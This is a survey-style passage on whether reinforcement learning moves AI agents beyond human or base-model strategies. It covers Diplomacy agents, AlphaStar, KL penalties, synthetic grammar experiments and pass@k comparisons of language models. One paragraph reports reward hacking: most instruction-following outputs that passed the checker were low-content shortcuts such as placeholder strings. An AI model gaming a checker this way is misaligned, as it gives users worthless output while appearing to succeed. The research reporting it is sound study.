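DORA did badly among human-like agents, but human-like agents did even worse among DORAs, and two DORAs from separate training runs could not work together either. Self-play seems to settle on one of many possible sets of conventions, and people use another, so DORA's trouble with human-like players is no sign that human play is peculiar. AlphaZero's runs also differed in their replies to the Ruy Lopez. Either reply was sound against any opponent, but in Diplomacy a similar chance difference between training runs can lose an agent most of its score.

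### Agents with a lasting tie to human play

The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but throughout training a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from a fixed imitation policy. Each simulated player received a random penalty coefficient, so some stayed close to human habits and others were freer to pursue points. In a real game, Diplodocus models all players as having coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1, but chooses its own action using 0.0001. (On the first turn it uses larger values, to produce more varied and human-like openings.) The human data therefore shape its predictions of other players far more than they restrict its own moves.

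Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents with the same network design in a pool of other programs, most of which relied on human data.

| Role of human games in training | Agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | DORA | 13% |
| Starting point only | DNVI | 15% |
| Starting point and source of candidate actions | DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| Penalty throughout training, two versions | Diplodocus-High and -Low | 28% and 29% |

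Starting from human games added only two points over starting from scratch, and DNVI drifted away from human play as its training continued. Without anything to keep the agent close to the human prior, reinforcement learning removed most of the prior's benefit. Diplodocus also used a different procedure for computing each turn's probabilities, so the comparison is imperfect. Jacob and colleagues found a similar ordering when they measured resemblance to human play directly. DORA's first choice matched 29.1% of human orders, while the first choice of the human-started agent in the 2021 experiments matched 37.8%.

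A tournament then tested four agents against 62 human participants over 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and ranked third, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. With 50 games per agent, the standard errors were three to four points, so the results separate Diplodocus from DORA but do not show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

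The fourth agent, BRBot, learned to score as highly as possible against opponents who behave exactly like the imitation network. Its average score was 23%. Its developers think it overfitted to that network, which blunders more often than people do. Diplodocus instead models its opponents as having human habits but also avoiding obviously bad moves.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. One considered Diplodocus-Low very weak, while another called its play exceptional. The third said it made some plays "you would not expect from a human player" that were stronger than human ones. Staying close to human conventions evidently still allowed unfamiliar tactics. By contrast, one expert thought DORA could not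 account for vindictiveness, because it kept playing as if a neighbour would not attack.

### StarCraft without human data

DeepMind's AlphaStar depended heavily on human data to play StarCraft II, a video game of economic planning and battle, even though the one-against-one game is zero-sum and a lack of shared conventions should not matter. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained it first to imitate recorded games and then by reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. During the second stage, a KL penalty discouraged AlphaStar from departing from the imitation policy. In some games it also received a reward for following a strategy, such as an order of construction, taken from a human game.

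To measure each part's effect, the developers trained simplified versions on one map, with both sides playing the same race. They assigned an Elo rating of zero to a bot that never acts. On that scale, the game's "very easy" bot rated 418.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
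| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning that started from an imitation of human play raised the agent's rating by only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it by another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without the penalty. If staying close to human play mainly limited the agent, the penalty should have lowered its rating.

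Vinyals and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. The new strategy succeeds only after a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation almost never produces. The penalty keeps the agent from abandoning human strategies that it cannot yet use well. This matches the theoretical prediction that reward training narrows a policy to what already succeeds.

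The simplified runs were short, so they do not show what self-play from scratch would achieve with far more computation. They also did not test a penalty for departing from a varied non-human policy, and such a penalty might have preserved exploration just as well. The full version of AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the imitation policy it started from and was kept close to during training rated above 84%. Human data helped AlphaStar surpass nearly all the people who might have supplied it, but a rating does not measure how familiar its strategies looked.

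### Removing or resetting the penalty in language models

The usual penalty discourages a language model from moving away from its starting point in reinforcement learning, which only indirectly keeps it close to human behaviour. Some developers who train with verifiable rewards have dropped this penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues left it out of *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so there is little point in holding it back. Their model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a plain version of GRPO.

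Removing the penalty may have contributed little to that gain. DAPO combines several changes, and no two runs in the published comparison differ only in the penalty. DAPO also treats diversity as a separate problem. Standard training discourages any single update from raising a token's probability by more than 20%, so a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, and rare continuations become more likely only slowly. DAPO raises this limit to 28%, which kept the model's outputs more varied.

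ProRL, another 2025 recipe, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. With ideal training, the round after each reset multiplies the odds of a rewarded strategy by the same factor again. With a coefficient of 0.2, the earlier strategy with a prior probability of 0.0001 would reach only 1.5% if the reference stayed fixed, but 69% after a second round and more than 99.99% after four. A penalty with a moving reference therefore limits how fast a model moves away from its base model, but not how far it can eventually go.

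Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) tested different penalty coefficients directly in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker assessed the final answer, and on instruction following, where a checker assessed whether the response obeyed explicit instructions about such things as length, format and keywords. In the penalty experiment, they took a model already trained on mathematics and continued training it on instruction following, with coefficients of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

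Without a penalty, the model improved at following instructions, but its mathematical performance fell sharply. The two weaker penalties only delayed that fall. With the penalty at 0.12, the model kept most of its mathematical performance but improved least at following instructions.

The coefficient was the only planned difference among these runs, so its steady relation to the outcome is fairly good evidence of cause. But Wei and colleagues ran each setting once, so they could not measure how much results vary between identical runs, and DORA's varied a great deal. A stronger penalty also slows learning, so a model may keep its old skills simply because it has learned less of the new task. Comparing checkpoints with equal gains on the new task would help to test this explanation. The experiment is also weak evidence about human data, because a KL penalty preserves whatever its reference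 policy does, whether or not people taught it, and much of the skill it protected here came from the earlier round of reinforcement learning.

### Why training can stay close without a penalty

A model can stay close to its starting policy even without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours solutions near that policy. In their experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised training that reached similar performance on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task.

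The source of the training samples affects how far a model moves from its base model, even when the final success rate is the same. Suppose again that a base model solves a problem by a standard method 9% of the time and by an unusual one 0.1% of the time. If training keeps only the model's correct attempts and makes it imitate them in their existing proportions, the divergence from the base model is $\ln(1/0.091)$, or about 2.4 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If a teacher instead supplies examples that all use the unusual method, learning them perfectly also makes the model succeed every time, but requires a divergence of $\ln(1/0.001)$, or about 6.9 nats.

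Training tends to stay close to the base model, but it can move far away. Learning to solve a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts requires a divergence of nearly 14 nats, and small changes over a long series of new tasks can add up to a large one. Staying close also does not preserve variety. In this example, simple reward training without a penalty makes the unusual method much rarer, even though the divergence is about 2.41 nats, only 0.01 more than the minimum.

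Wei and colleagues found a similar loss when models were trained on one task and tested on another. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a standard instruction-following test at pass@1, but 9.8 points lower at pass@32. It had become more reliable on some prompts but no longer succeeded on others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the same pattern. The lost prompts matter more for later training than the average score does, because training cannot reinforce successes that the model no longer produces.

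### Changes of strategy that a distance can miss

KL divergence adds up changes in probability regardless of what effect the words have. Suppose a model always replaces 100 words in a proof with synonyms that the base model would each have chosen 10% of the time. The divergence is about 230 nats, yet the proof is the same. Conversely, one early word can commit a model to a different approach, and the rest of the text may then add little divergence.

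Wei and colleagues measured change at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed about 0.69. On competition mathematics problems, the Qwen3-8B model from the instruction-following runs diverged from the base model by an average of 0.595 at the first token, but the median over all tokens was below 0.0001. The trained model's most likely first word was now "Answer", which the base model had given an average probability of about 1.9%. Making such a word certain adds only about 4 nats of KL divergence, or 0.004 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

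After that opening, the model tended to state an answer immediately instead of working toward one. During instruction-following training, the share of mathematics problems on which every sampled attempt failed rose from 20.3% to 64.1%, even though the average change per token was very small.

To test whether the opening mattered, the researchers forced the trained models to begin as the base model would, or with a step-by-step phrase, and then let them continue freely. This raised pass@32 for both models on two sets of mathematics problems without changing their parameters. The trained models therefore still had much of the lost ability, but had stopped beginning their answers in a way that used it. In the reverse test, forcing a direct-answer opening on the base models hurt Qwen3-8B but had a neutral or even positive effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the opening cannot be the whole explanation.

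Wei's team also tried to strengthen the step-by-step habit in advance. Before instruction-following training, they fine-tuned the base model on 50 correct solutions that all began with an explicit derivation. After 70 steps of reinforcement learning, only 3.3% of its responses to competition problems began with a direct answer. By step 100, all of them did. More intensive fine-tuning did not make the step-by-step habit last longer. The reward came only from instruction-following tasks, so nothing in the training discouraged the habit of answering directly from spreading to mathematics, where it did harm.

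The new behaviour was often poor even on the task that rewarded it. Of the responses that passed the instruction checker at the end of training, a separate language model classed 73.5% as shortcuts, such as very short texts or strings of required placeholders with little content. Few users would accept these as answers. People can recognise the shortcuts at once, and the base model could already produce them.

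## Controlled experiments on small models with known training data

When a trained model uses a strategy that its base model never produced in a thousand samples, the strategy may be new, or it may have been in the pretraining data but unlikely to be sampled. Outsiders can't tell which is true for the Qwen models that Wei and colleagues studied, because they can't search all the text those models learned from. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves, so they can check whether the data contained a given strategy.

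A base model can still give some probability to a strategy that is missing from its training data, since networks often produce combinations absent from it. Experiments with known data can show whether reinforcement learning makes the model use such strategies reliably.

### A grammar taught one step at a time

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a puzzle from 20 letters. Each letter can expand into any of one to three fixed strings of two to six letters. No two letters share a string, so each string contracts back to exactly one letter. In their example grammar, *a* can expand to *qs*, *q* to *nd*, and *s* to *iq*.

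A network was trained from scratch on random chains of 5 to 50 steps that had no goal. Each step was a single expansion or contraction, so no step combined two contractions.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a single letter several times and gave the model the resulting word to contract back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the output was in the right format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps in between obeyed the grammar.

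Suppose the letter is *a* and the word is *ndiq*. The model could earn the reward in any of these ways:

| Type of solution | Steps | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Single contractions only | ndiq → qiq → qs → a | Yes |
| With a *parallel* step, which contracts *nd* and *iq* at once | ndiq → qs → a | Yes |
| With a *macro* step, which contracts *iq* to *s* and then *qs* to *a* | ndiq → qiq → a | Yes |
| With *spurious* steps | ndiq → qq → a | No |

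The model could write only 256 tokens, and each step spelled out the whole word before and after the change. A solution made of single contractions fits within this limit at difficulty level 1, but is one step too long at level 2 and two steps too long at level 3. The problems keep getting longer up to level 5. Training used only the first three levels.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems. It solved 10 of the 16 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. It therefore failed more than 32,000 attempts at the two hardest levels, which puts its average chance of success there below about 0.01% per attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

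### How valid shortcuts displaced invalid ones

Early in training, the successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about 12,500. Parallel steps came later. The model discovered new macros fastest at around iteration 10,000, but by the end it was mostly reusing macros from earlier checkpoints.

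Neither the data nor the reward contained a macro, so the model probably produced the first ones by accident, when it skipped a line and still wrote a valid result. If the skip saved enough space to finish the problem, the model would then earn a reward.

Random slips should also produce many invalid shortcuts, which the reward did not directly penalise. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *rejection fine-tuning*, which samples attempts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. Both methods used the same prompts and reward, with four attempts per prompt. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off. It also found some macros, but far more of its shortcuts were spurious, and their share stayed high throughout training.

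The difference comes from what each method does with failures. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts at the same prompt succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes the shortcut more common if

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive and less common if it is negative. If two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning looks only at the two successes, finds the rewrite in one of them, and trains the model to copy it along with everything else in that solution.

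This filter removes only invalid steps that tend to occur in failed attempts. If an invalid rewrite had reliably led to the right letter, GRPO would have strengthened it just as it strengthened the valid macros. The two methods would push the model in the same direction if they made very small updates and had unlimited samples, so GRPO's advantage comes from learning repeatedly from small batches.

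### What pretraining has to supply

The pretraining chains contained no shortcuts, but they still affected whether models developed them. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the chains favoured contractions. For example, when three expansions and one contraction were possible, the contraction's probability was 4/7 in the standard setting and 1/4 with no extra weight. Models pretrained on chains that gave contractions little or no extra weight never reliably developed macro or parallel steps.

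Extra weight makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions as an intermediate setting but shorter unbroken runs of them. The model trained on it did about as badly as the one with no extra weight. It evidently needed training on examples that reduce a word over several consecutive steps before it could learn to compress those steps.

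Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pretraining exposure to a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend its skills there. They trained small models on arithmetic word problems set in places such as zoos and schools. In one experiment, the pretraining data covered one setting thoroughly but included only the simplest problems, those with two operations, from another. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths from both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models did not transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

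The difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning also mattered. Models pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations improved at pass@128 on longer problems if reinforcement learning used 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the structure of correct solutions in the second setting with that of solutions from the first. The models mostly repeated known structures on short problems but produced more new ones on long problems. A solution counted as correct only if its steps matched the reference solution, so the problem itself determined the new structure. The result is therefore weaker evidence of invention than it seems.

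### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started from a released model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they controlled only the training they added. They taught it 25 functions that alter text strings, under meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses a string, so applying them in that order turns "book" into "bok" and then "kob". In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and had to predict the result.

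The researchers trained on pairs drawn from some of the functions and tested on combinations of the others.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The test functions did not appear in the training pairs, so the model cannot have succeeded by memorising pairs. It also reached about 15% on combinations of four. On combinations of five, its lead over the model from the first stage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more reliable, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts, as it often does in the disputed measurements on released models.

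The types of error also changed. On three-function problems, the other models' most common error was to analyse a single function and ignore the composition. After reinforcement learning on pairs, that error disappeared, and most failures came from getting an individual function wrong.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of functions, raised this to 35% without further Countdown practice. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar dependence, finding that teaching the separate skills first gave reinforcement learning a better foundation than fine-tuning on composite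 problems.

Llama had been trained on a great deal of computer code before the reinforcement learning began, and code is full of functions applied to the results of other functions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have revived a pattern learned from code and applied it to unfamiliar functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this objection, and it is the main reason their grammar experiment is better evidence of a new strategy.

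Their follow-up on a released model is open to the same objection. They taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits by removing one gate at a time, with invented symbols for the gates, and again set a length limit too short for solving some problems one step at a time. The fine-tuned model rarely solved these problems even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Every solution used at least one valid macro.

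One macro turns "X xor (Y xor Y)" into X, since "Y xor Y" is always false. The trained model applied it correctly in all 20 test circuits where it was relevant, each with different variables. It also applied a related macro, "X or (Y xor Y)", in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required it. But it missed all 11 opportunities to use the absorption law, which has a different structure and reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X. All these rules are standard Boolean algebra and were almost certainly in Qwen's pretraining data, so the experiment shows that macros can develop in a larger model but gives little evidence about whether they were new to it.

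### Experiments that found no new strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) varied which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning. Some of their arithmetic problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and the model had to find the result. Others gave the operations and the result, and the model had to find the starting number. A model could work forward through the operations, which suits the first type, or backward, which suits the second. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then trained them with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

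| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies quickly learned which to use for each type of problem. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding starting numbers but stayed at about 12% on the other type. Neither single-strategy model learned the missing strategy, even though it is simple.

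Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems that chained several calculations. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

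Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also found a negative result. Their models wrote short programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. Many combinations in such a task are equivalent to a single operation. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is already one of the 119. After the researchers removed such cases, a model fine-tuned only on single operations solved no two-operation problems, and reinforcement learning left it at zero. Fine-tuning on 250 genuine two-operation examples raised the share solved within 64 attempts to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning added about two percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it did not extend the skill to longer programs.

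How often the model succeeded by chance before training probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the easiest combinations, some of which their model already solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five, and Ma and Anand's model had no successes to reinforce. The base model barrier predicts failure in cases like these. Training time may also matter, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, while macros in the grammar experiment took about 5,000 iterations to begin spreading, though the two counts are not directly comparable.

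The studies also differed in how strongly they tied the trained model to its starting model. Yuan and colleagues used no KL penalty, Abdulsalam and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 0.05. Even 0.05 is a weak restraint if the formula for the ideal policy is a guide, and doubling it to 0.1 made little difference in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' tests. A lack of early success is more likely to be the obstacle than the KL penalty.

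Other experiments suggest that composition has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, up from almost none. They still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same failure in mathematics problems that required a new kind of solution, and its models also struggled to combine skills they had mastered separately. Problems that require a new combination are hard to distinguish from those that require a new kind of solution, because a solution that seems new may combine parts the researchers did not list.

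### Does assembling familiar parts count as leaving them?

In the positive results, models built new procedures out of parts they already had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that training can succeed on a task even if the base model never produces a complete solution, because the base model may already have the separate parts. The grammar model clearly went beyond familiar strategies, if "familiar" means what its base model would produce. It solved problems that the base model had failed thousands of times, using steps that appeared nowhere in its data.

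It did not move far from strategies people would recognise, since anyone who knows the grammar can unpack a macro into ordinary contractions. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to the patterns that chess experts learn to see as units, and to lemmas in mathematics. But the experiment could not have produced a strategy that was both valid and incomprehensible, because every valid solution in the grammar is a series of single contractions, possibly compressed.

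Similarly, every proof consists of standard inferences, yet some proofs astonish mathematicians. Using only familiar parts is therefore a loose constraint. With 25 functions there are 15,625 ways to apply three in a row and about 244 million ways to apply six, and nobody could be familiar with them all. The practical limit is how far training extends a model's ability to combine functions, and in these experiments it did so only a short way. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy halved between three functions and four. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and with unseen arrangements of operations. The models mastered shallow arrangements, which split the work evenly between subtasks, before deep and lopsided ones, and their performance on some lopsided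 ones remained unreliable.

### From invented symbols to human games

The synthetic tasks differ from ordinary language-model training in ways that could shift the results in either direction. The length limit in the grammar experiment strongly favored shortcuts. Without it, the familiar solution would earn the same reward as a shortcut, and theory predicts that it would remain more likely. Human text also contains many ready-made combinations, such as named theorems and standard algorithms. A model that has learned these may have less need to build its own, or it may use them as larger parts and get further.

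Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, came closer to testing a human-data prior while still controlling the training data. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters from scratch on online chess games between people. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. The continuations used to teach this were generated by the pretrained models themselves, so human games remained the main source of the moves the models considered.

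On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposing effects help explain why pass@1 improved throughout but pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

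A 5% threshold is a lenient test of novelty. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would play each one about 3% of the time. AlphaGo's move 37, by comparison, had a prior probability of about 0.01%. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can recover moves to which its human-trained model gave low probability, but not that it can find moves people almost never play.

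Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also solved more puzzles after it, and the two rankings almost matched. This doesn't prove that human habits themselves helped, because more pretraining also adds general chess knowledge. But there was no sign that closer imitation of people left a model more stuck. With training, the models wrote out a wider and better range of candidate moves, but they looked no further ahead and still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

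## Measurements on released language models before and after reinforcement learning

In Shen and colleagues' chess models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout but hardly changed pass@16 in the larger ones. Researchers have made the same comparison on dozens of released language models. They give a base model and its RL-trained version the same problems, have each model attempt them hundreds or thousands of times, and record which problems each solves at least once. If the base model solves everything the trained model solves, training has probably made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model solves some problems that the base model never does, training may have added an ability. The test doesn't require the pretraining data, so outsiders can run it on any model whose base version is public.

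### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@1000 falls

Suppose training changes the chance of success per attempt on 100 problems as follows.

| Number of problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
| 30 | 1% | 60% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, with pass@1 rising from 10.6% to 37%. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of the 80 problems it has any chance of solving, while the trained model solves about 50. The two models perform equally well at about 70 attempts. This could happen if training strengthened a method that suits the second group of problems and suppressed one that the third group needs. With a million attempts per problem, the trained model would solve the third group too, so only its practical support has shrunk.

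### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to mathematics, programming and problems that include images.

| Task | Models before reinforcement learning | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Six sets, from school exercises to AIME 2024 |
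| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista and MathVision, without multiple-choice questions |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning started directly from pretrained models, while in the other two areas it started from models that developers had already fine-tuned. The largest k was usually 128, 256 or 1,024, and it was 1,024 for AIME 2024.

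The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME, two especially strong trained models, one of them trained with DAPO, led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but were still overtaken. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model missed and missed four that its base model solved.

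To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
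| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Pass@1 on the training problems kept climbing, which suggests the model was increasingly fitting those problems. Much of the narrowing may come from training past the point where it helps much. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

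These runs had no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. The formula for the ideal policy gives no reason to expect this drop, since the penalty is meant to preserve alternatives. A penalty this small hardly limits the ideal policy, so the drop must come from how training proceeds. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that a KL penalty always preserves the base model's variety.

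To check whether the base models had guessed their correct answers, Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school exercises, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore does not explain most of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

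Their evidence that the trained models' solutions were "already present" in the base models is weaker. For two AIME problems, they found that the base model gave 16 of the trained model's answers as much probability, on average per token, as it gave its own more typical answers. But an average over many tokens can hide one decisive change, as it did in Wei and colleagues' models, which changed mainly at the first word.

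Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. They conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, brings in new reasoning patterns. However, DeepSeek-R1 was produced by reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, and the experiment can't show whether what the smaller model learned came from the larger model's pretraining or from its reinforcement learning.

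The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues write that reinforcement learning in the open-source community may not yet have given language models an "AlphaGo moment" like move 37. They also report the same result in a preliminary test on Magistral-medium, which they describe as near the frontier in reasoning. They attribute the limit to current methods and suggest that more varied training tasks, feedback on intermediate steps and interaction with tools could help overcome it.

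### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

A pass@k score can stay constant while a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the results problem by problem, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. Their tests covered mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
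|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Testing one model twice would also show some gains and losses, because a model solves its hardest problems only occasionally. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

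Most of the benefit came on problems that both models could solve. On a difficult graph-colouring task, which requires colouring points so that no two connected points match, ProRL raised the first-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL raised the first-attempt success rate from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved only 30% of questions and the base model solved 40%.

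Further training on a narrow set of problems does not always cause this loss. Wu and colleagues compared DAPO with supervised training on worked solutions, using the same base model and mathematics problems for both. Supervised training kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six test sets, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 36% for the supervised model, but within 256 attempts it solved 55%, compared with 67%. Worked solutions can contain steps that the base model rarely writes, so they also gave the supervised model information that the DAPO model could get only through its own attempts.

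Wu and colleagues also found that a model's wording can become more varied while its answers become more uniform. On mathematics problems, average next-token entropy rose from 0.44 before ProRL's training to 0.52 after it, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A developer who watches only the token probabilities could conclude that a model is exploring more when its answers are converging.

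### Similar accuracy without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good existing solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method that needs no training or answer checker. It aims to sample each complete solution $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the solution's probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 4$, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

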